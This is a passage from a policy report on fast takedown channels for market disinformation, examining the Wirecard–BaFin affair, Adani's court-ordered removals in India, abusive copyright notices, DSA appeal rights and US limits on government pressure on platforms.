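None of these deadlines is short enough to protect prices, which moved within minutes of the false Pentagon and SEC posts. Platforms can act before a deadline expires, but there is little evidence of how quickly they do. The European Commission counted at least 349 orders under the terrorist content regulation by the end of 2023 and reported that most led to quick removal. Those orders came from authorities that had already decided the content was illegal. Meta's figures for India give the number of restrictions but not how long each took.

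The same deadlines seem much more effective against slower schemes. A three-hour limit would have removed most of the exchange's fake pages weeks earlier, and could greatly reduce the audience for a bank rumour that spreads in public posts over a day. In models, too, faster removal helps most with content that keeps reaching new viewers.

A legislature could set a five-minute deadline for removing posts about listed companies, but Captain Hiner's checks on the Pentagon story alone took about that long. A platform would therefore have to remove whatever its partner flagged without checking it. That might be acceptable when the SEC reports a hijacked account, but it would be dangerous when a listed company reports an article about its own finances, because the company may be lying.

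## When the flagged claim is true: Wirecard and Adani

Wirecard, a German payments company, told that kind of lie in January 2019, and Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, took its side. Six years later an Indian court let the Adani group, a conglomerate that runs airports and power stations, get articles about it removed before the journalists could respond. Neither dispute was about AI, and BaFin never asked a platform to delete anything. But both cases show how officials treat a listed company's complaints about its critics, and a takedown partnership for market disinformation would receive many such complaints.

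### BaFin and the Financial Times

On 30 January 2019 the Financial Times, relying on a whistle-blower, reported that a Wirecard accountant in Singapore had used forged and backdated contracts. Wirecard called the report "false, inaccurate, misleading and defamatory". The table follows the chronology in *The Wirecard scandal and the role of Bafin* (Jakubeit, 2021).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 January 2019 | The article appears, and the shares fall from €167 to €108 within two days |
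| 1 February | BaFin opens an investigation into possible market manipulation |
| About a week after the article | Singapore police raid Wirecard's offices |
| 18 February | BaFin bans short selling of Wirecard shares for two months |
| March | Singapore prosecutors say they are investigating eight Wirecard subsidiaries, and Wirecard sues the newspaper |
| 10 April | BaFin files a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists and several short sellers |
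| October | The newspaper publishes internal documents that point to inflated sales, and Wirecard's supervisory board hires the accountants KPMG |
| 28 April 2020 | KPMG reports that it cannot verify most of the profits from 2016 to 2018 |
| 18 June | Wirecard discloses signs of false bank confirmations for €1.9 billion, and the shares fall about 60% within minutes |
| 25 June | Wirecard files for insolvency, and the shares drop to €3.50 |

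Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, so they have a motive to spread bad news whether or not it is true. BusinessLIVE's *Germany bans Wirecard ‘shorting’ as prosecutors probe journalist* (2019) reports that BaFin had never before banned the short selling of a single company's shares.

BaFin had some reason to suspect a plot. In February 2016 anonymous authors calling themselves Zatarra Research published about 100 pages accusing Wirecard of corruption and fraud, and the shares fell by more than a fifth. Munich prosecutors concluded in December 2018 that this was market manipulation. At the start of February 2019, the prosecutors passed BaFin a claim from a Wirecard lawyer that Bloomberg journalists had demanded €6 million not to join in the negative coverage. The lawyer had no credible witness, the prosecutors seem not to have checked, and Wirecard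 had apparently invented the story.

The evidence against BaFin's position was stronger. Before the ban, police had already raided Wirecard's Singapore offices, and Germany's central bank had told BaFin that it saw no danger to the wider market. Bloomberg's *Wirecard Regulator Pursued Critics After a Probe Found Nothing* (2021) describes a review by the Frankfurt stock exchange's surveillance unit, covering platforms that handled about 59% of trading in the shares. Almost two months before BaFin filed its complaint, the unit found no clear evidence of manipulation. A BaFin spokeswoman said the regulator sees more trading data than the exchange does.

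By 10 April BaFin also knew that Singapore prosecutors were investigating Wirecard, as the newspaper had reported. Jakubeit points out that BaFin could still have suspected the journalists of timing their articles to suit short sellers. But Munich prosecutors closed the case against the journalists in September 2020, and a Daily Herald report quotes the prosecutors' finding that the coverage was "fundamentally accurate". The prosecutors found no evidence of concrete contacts between the journalists and short sellers.

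BaFin asked the private body that examined German company accounts to look at Wirecard's. The body had 15 employees and reportedly put one on the case. It finished in July 2020, after Wirecard's insolvency.

An investor who believed Wirecard, bought €10,000 of its shares at €108 after the first fall, and held them until the day it filed for insolvency had about €320 left.

### What a fast channel would have removed

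If BaFin had been a trusted flagger in February 2019, it could have reported posts for suspected market manipulation if they shared or summarised the newspaper's article. It could not have used the channel against the newspaper's own website, because Article 22 covers only online platforms. Each notice would have come from the competent public authority, with the company's firm denial attached, and a conscientious moderator would probably have removed the posts.

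That moderator could not have discovered the mistake from the information available. KPMG's later audit took about six months, reportedly employed 40 people and cost around €10 million, and still could not establish whether most of the profits existed.

Professional investors would have read the newspaper anyway. Removing the posts would mainly have kept the news from small investors, who were heavily exposed because Wirecard was then the most traded share in Germany's retail market.

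The Zatarra report would have been even easier to remove. Its authors were anonymous, at least one had bet that the shares would fall, and they set a target price of €0.00. The price dropped at once, and the company called the report "wholly untrue". These are also typical features of a price hoax. According to Focus Malaysia's *Germany’s long, lonely campaign*, Fraser Perring, one of the authors, says he sent BaFin his findings in February 2016. He says he heard nothing until he learned in 2018 that he was under criminal investigation. The shares fell below €1 in August 2020.

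The SEC knew its account had been hijacked and had no reason to lie about it. Wirecard also knew the truth about its bank balances, but it had a reason to lie because the truth would have ruined it. A platform therefore needs evidence from someone other than the company before removing a claim about the company's financial accounts.

AI makes a false denial easier to believe. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) calls this the "liar's dividend". Once people know that fakes are common, someone caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake. In 2019 the Financial Times published an internal Wirecard spreadsheet. A company in the same position now could say that AI had produced the spreadsheet, and a platform would have no original to compare it with.

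A regulator's staff can also have a financial stake in the company. BaFin employees traded Wirecard shares and derivatives in 2019 and 2020, although the EU's securities regulator found that nobody directly responsible for supervising the company had done so. Trusted flaggers must be independent of platforms, but those that flag market falsehoods also need to be independent of the companies they protect.

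### 221 links in 36 hours

On 6 September 2025 a civil judge in Delhi granted Adani Enterprises, the Adani group's flagship company, an order against five named journalists, several websites and unnamed "John Doe" defendants without hearing any of them. According to Bar and Bench's *Delhi court lifts gag order against Paranjoy Guha Thakurta* (2025), the company claimed that critical articles had cost its stakeholders billions of dollars and that their writers had "aligned with anti-India interests".

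The appeal ruling, Rohini Courts' *Ravi Nair and Ors. Vs. Adani Enterprises Ltd. And Ors* (2025), quotes the order, which gave the defendants five days to delete "incorrect and unverified and prima facie defamatory" material and platforms 36 hours to remove any such material that Adani sent them. Adani could also report similar articles it found later, and the defendants and platforms had to remove them without another ruling. This gave the company a fast takedown channel in which it flagged material and, in practice, decided whether it had to be removed.

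The government widened the order's reach. On 16 September the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting sent notices listing 138 YouTube videos and 83 Instagram posts. South First's *Modi government rushes to shut down critical content against Adani* (2025) reports that the notices went to 12 news outlets and journalists, and that even those who were not parties to the case had 36 hours to comply.

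The list included much more than investigations of the company. The news site Newslaundry had to remove 42 videos, and The News Minute's *Govt orders takedown of 138 YouTube videos, 83 Instagram posts on Adani* describes one that only asked viewers to subscribe but contained a screenshot of an Adani story. Another news site, The Wire, received a notice for a single Instagram post about the SEC's allegations against the group, according to its article *Newslaundry, Ravish Kumar Agree on Status Quo*. The judge's order had expressly allowed fair and accurate reporting of investigations and court proceedings, so that post should probably have been exempt.

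The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders accuses the ministry of acting as a mere "post office" that never checked whether the items met the order's conditions (*India: Court allows Adani subsidiary to demand removal of content it deems defamatory*). The government's lawyer later told the Delhi High Court that the notices only informed people about the order. Kunal Majumder of the Committee to Protect Journalists called the removals an attempt to silence legitimate reporting (*Indian government uses court order to censor reporting on Adani*, 2025).

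### Appeals that came after the deadline

Four of the named journalists won their appeal on 18 September. The appeal judge, Ashish Aggarwal, found that the lower court should have heard the journalists first, particularly since the articles had been public for about a year. He objected that Adani could have future articles removed based on its own opinion of them. He added that removing the articles at this stage amounted to deciding the case without a trial, because nobody could undo the damage if the articles later proved lawful. He did not rule on whether they were defamatory.

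Even if the ministry had sent its notices at midnight at the end of 16 September, the 36 hours would have run out an hour before the hearing began at 1 p.m. The appeal was unusually quick, but it still came too late for anyone who met the deadline. Under the three-hour limit that India adopted in February 2026, platforms would have had even less time to question the list.

The ruling covered only those four journalists. On 25 September another judge released a fifth, Paranjoy Guha Thakurta, from the order until the trial court had heard him. The Tribune reports that the same judge gave Newslaundry no interim relief, because Adani had not named it in the lawsuit and it could not claim to be an aggrieved party. Newslaundry could still separately challenge any action against the platforms that hosted its videos.

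The next day the Delhi High Court recorded an agreement between Adani, Newslaundry and the journalist Ravish Kumar, which Thapliyal (2025) describes in *Newslaundry, Ravish Kumar Reach Understanding With Adani Enterprises*. Until the civil judge decided whether to grant a temporary injunction, Adani would seek no more removals from the two, and anything they had already deleted would stay offline. The agreement left a publisher who had complied quickly worse off than one who had waited.

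The underlying allegations remain disputed. US prosecutors had charged the group's chairman, Gautam Adani, with securities and wire fraud, but later asked to drop the case. Bar and Bench's *US court refuses to immediately drop Adani indictment* (2026) reports that the judge first demanded better reasons. Hindustan Times' *Gautam Adani welcomes big legal relief by US court* (2026) reports that the judge then dismissed the charges in August 2026 and barred prosecutors from bringing them again. No jury heard the evidence. The Wire's post could still be accurate, because the US regulator did make the allegations, whether or not they were correct.

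Ravi Nair, one of the four journalists who won the appeal, lost a separate criminal case. Newslaundry's *Gujarat HC rejects Ravi Nair’s plea for interim release* (2026) reports that a magistrate convicted him of defamation in February 2026 over tweets and articles about the group and sentenced him to a year in prison. He appealed, spent about a week in custody in September and then got bail. In November the Gujarat High Court refused to let him add evidence, according to LiveLaw's *Adani Defamation Case* (2026). The conviction gives Adani's complaints more support than Wirecard's ever had, but it does not settle whether the videos and posts on the ministry's list were lawful.

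Adani has since obtained another removal order. On 26 October 2026 the High Court in Kolkata ordered YouTube, X and Instagram to take down posts of *The Friendship Files*, a 36-minute film by Sabeer Bhatia, a co-founder of the email service Hotmail. The film accuses Prime Minister Narendra Modi and Gautam Adani of cronyism, which the government and the group deny. Geo News' *Indian court orders takedown of documentary on Adani, Modi* (2026) reports that the company told the court some investors had made inquiries because of the film. The court called the film a "dramatised narrative". The order lasts until 31 January 2027, so viewers in India may lose access for three months before anyone rules on whether the film is accurate.

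Other Indian judges have become more cautious. *Delhi High Court Recalls Gag Order Against 'The Wire'* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the court withdrew a ban on future articles by The Wire in a case brought by a former Delhi official, calling such bans in defamation cases legally unsustainable. *Gag on reporting about Indiabulls* (Srivastava, 2026) reports that in November the court told a trial court to quickly re-examine an order against reporting on the Indiabulls group, which was also made without a hearing and required the removal of a 2019 article. A seven-year-old article is unlikely to do enough new damage to justify ordering its removal before hearing its author.

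### Copyright notices against news reports

Someone who wants to hide accurate reporting can also send a copyright notice, which alleges only that a page copies someone else's work, not that it is false. That claim is easy to fake. The sender copies a critical article onto an obscure blog, gives the copy an earlier date and reports the original to a search engine or web host as the copy. A reviewer who only compares the two dates will remove the real article.

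In 2020 the Wall Street Journal investigation *Google Hides News, Tricked by Fake Claims* found hundreds of cases in which people, often under apparently false identities, had made Google remove links to articles alleging wrongdoing. Google then reviewed its removals and restored more than 52,000 links. Shreya Tewari (2022), of Harvard's Lumen project, which archives takedown notices, found nearly 34,000 notices, sent over about two and a half years, that used backdated copies of articles to seek such removals.

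Some firms sell help with suppressing real reports. In February 2023, journalists coordinated by the non-profit Forbidden Stories published an investigation of Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation company, based on about 50,000 leaked internal documents. Eliminalia's clients included people accused or convicted of fraud. Its methods included false copyright complaints and fake news sites that pushed real reports down the search results.

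These notices did not come through takedown partnerships, and an approved flagger would risk its status by sending them. But they show that a fast channel attracts people with something to hide. AI makes this kind of abuse easier, since a language model can fill a fake news site with plausible articles around the one backdated copy.

### Reasons, complaints and outside review

When a platform removes someone's post, the DSA gives that person several rights that the recipients of the Adani notices lacked. Under Article 17, the platform must tell them which law or rule it applied, what facts it relied on, whether a notice prompted the removal and whether it used automation. It has to name the sender of the notice only where strictly necessary, so if a regulator flagged an article about a company's accounts, the author might learn that there had been a notice but not that the regulator had sent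 it.

Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform cannot decide the complaint by software alone. Flaggers can also complain if the platform rejects their notices. The law requires a "timely" decision but sets no number of days.

According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million platform decisions between 2024 and early 2026, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. A platform's first decision is therefore often wrong when users contest it. The 30% figure is not an error rate for all removals, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, and the total covers every kind of decision, including spam and suspended accounts.

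A user who loses can take the dispute to an independent body certified under Article 21. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for very complex disputes. The user pays little or nothing, while the platform pays fees. The Commission reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, reported an overturn rate above three-quarters in its first months, partly because it ruled for the user by default when a platform failed to supply the disputed post.

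The bodies' decisions don't bind platforms, though users can still go to court. The number of disputes is very small compared with 165 million complaints, so most people who lose their internal complaint evidently don't take it further.

Delay is the bigger weakness. If a platform had deleted a post about the Financial Times article on the day it appeared, and the author had gone straight to an outside body, the 90 days would have ended on 30 April 2019. By then BaFin's short-selling ban had expired, and BaFin had filed its complaint against the journalists nearly three weeks earlier. Three months is a reasonable time to weigh evidence, but it is too long to help an investor decide whether to sell.

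Under the half-life formula, an accurate tweet that a platform removes after 30 minutes loses about 77% of its views. Restoring it even a day later recovers almost none of them, because feeds by then show newer posts. An appeal over a fast-moving post can therefore correct the record without recovering the lost audience. A platform could reduce the damage by showing a restored post as if it were new.

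Article 23 requires platforms, after a warning, to suspend for a reasonable time the handling of notices from anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded ones. This should work against a careless organisation that uses its own name, but it is much less effective against someone who invents a new identity for each false copyright notice. It would not have applied to BaFin, which could have sent a few well-argued notices about Wirecard and been wrong in good faith.

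### What US officials may ask of a platform

The US First Amendment protects people from government censorship, including censorship through a private company. It does not protect fraud, so a regulator can safely report a fake broker's website. Officials may also try to persuade a platform to remove other content, but they may not coerce the platform. A false rumour about a company is a harder case, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false.

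The Court applied the rule on coercion to a financial regulator in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, in May 2024. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises insurers. The gun rights group alleged that after a school shooting in 2018, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that this, if true, was unconstitutional coercion. To tell persuasion from threats, courts look at the official's tone and power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. In July 2025, an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from the group's claim for compensation.

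By that test, an SEC email asking X to shut an intruder out of the SEC's own account is harmless. A request to Meta to delete criticism of a bank is more doubtful, because the SEC has power over Meta as a listed company, and even a polite request might sound like a warning. British and EU reforms rely on this kind of pressure, but in the United States a credible threat of punishment can make the request unlawful.

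Proving coercion is difficult, as *Murthy v. Missouri* showed a month later. Two states and five social media users had sued federal officials who pressed platforms to act against posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court rejected their request for an injunction by six votes to three because they lacked standing, the right to bring the case. They had not shown that a particular official caused a platform to restrict a particular plaintiff's posts, or was likely to do so again. Platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had begun doing so before some of the contacts. The Court did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought that at least one plaintiff had standing and that the pressure was blatantly unconstitutional.

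A user in the plaintiffs' position needs to know who asked for the removal and whether the platform acted because of that request. The DSA's statement of reasons provides part of that information, but American law has no general equivalent. A US takedown partnership would be easier to challenge, and therefore easier to trust, if the platform published every government notice.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies not to use their resources to abridge Americans' speech unconstitutionally. The order doesn't stop the SEC from reporting fraud, but it probably makes officials more reluctant to flag anything short of fraud.

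### Visa bans on European campaigners

On 23 December 2025 the Trump administration's State Department announced visa restrictions on five Europeans whom it accused of organised efforts to coerce American platforms into censoring American views. They were Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who championed the DSA; Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, who lead the German group HateAid.

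Of the three organisations, only HateAid was a trusted flagger. It supports victims of online abuse and does not specialise in financial fraud. Ahmed's group mainly publishes research on harmful content, and Melford's rates news sites for advertisers. Neither activity gives a group priority in a platform's queue.

The free-speech case against European flaggers is more serious than the visa bans might suggest. Platforms prefer one set of rules worldwide, so pressure from Brussels can change what Americans are allowed to post. Flaggers have official approval, and a platform that neglects their notices risks a fine, which gives a nominally voluntary decision some of the force of an order. A group that campaigns on an issue may also read the law broadly. Wirecard strengthens this case, because even a professional regulator with legal powers and no political campaign mistook accurate reporting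 for manipulation.

Flaggers reply that they report content they believe is illegal and that the platform decides whether to remove it. Platforms left up nearly half of the items that the Austrian flagger ÖIAT reported in 2025, which supports their claim that notices are not orders. Users can also appeal, and coordinators can remove a bad flagger's status. Von Hodenberg and Ballon called the bans an act of repression by a government trying to silence its critics, and the European Commission also condemned the bans.

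The reply is convincing about individual notices but less convincing about the rules behind them, because when a platform changes its worldwide policy to avoid a European fine, there is no notice to contest. The visa bans don't address that problem, and they punish people for lawful advocacy, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of protecting speech. Ahmed, a legal permanent resident of the United States, sued immediately, and a federal judge in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

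A financial flagger such as the Central Bank of Ireland would be easier to defend than a hate-speech group as long as it reports unauthorised brokers, whose ads are unlawful whatever opinion they express. It would lose that advantage if it began flagging claims about a company's solvency. The threat of a visa ban could also discourage people from working for small flagging groups, few of which have staff to spare.
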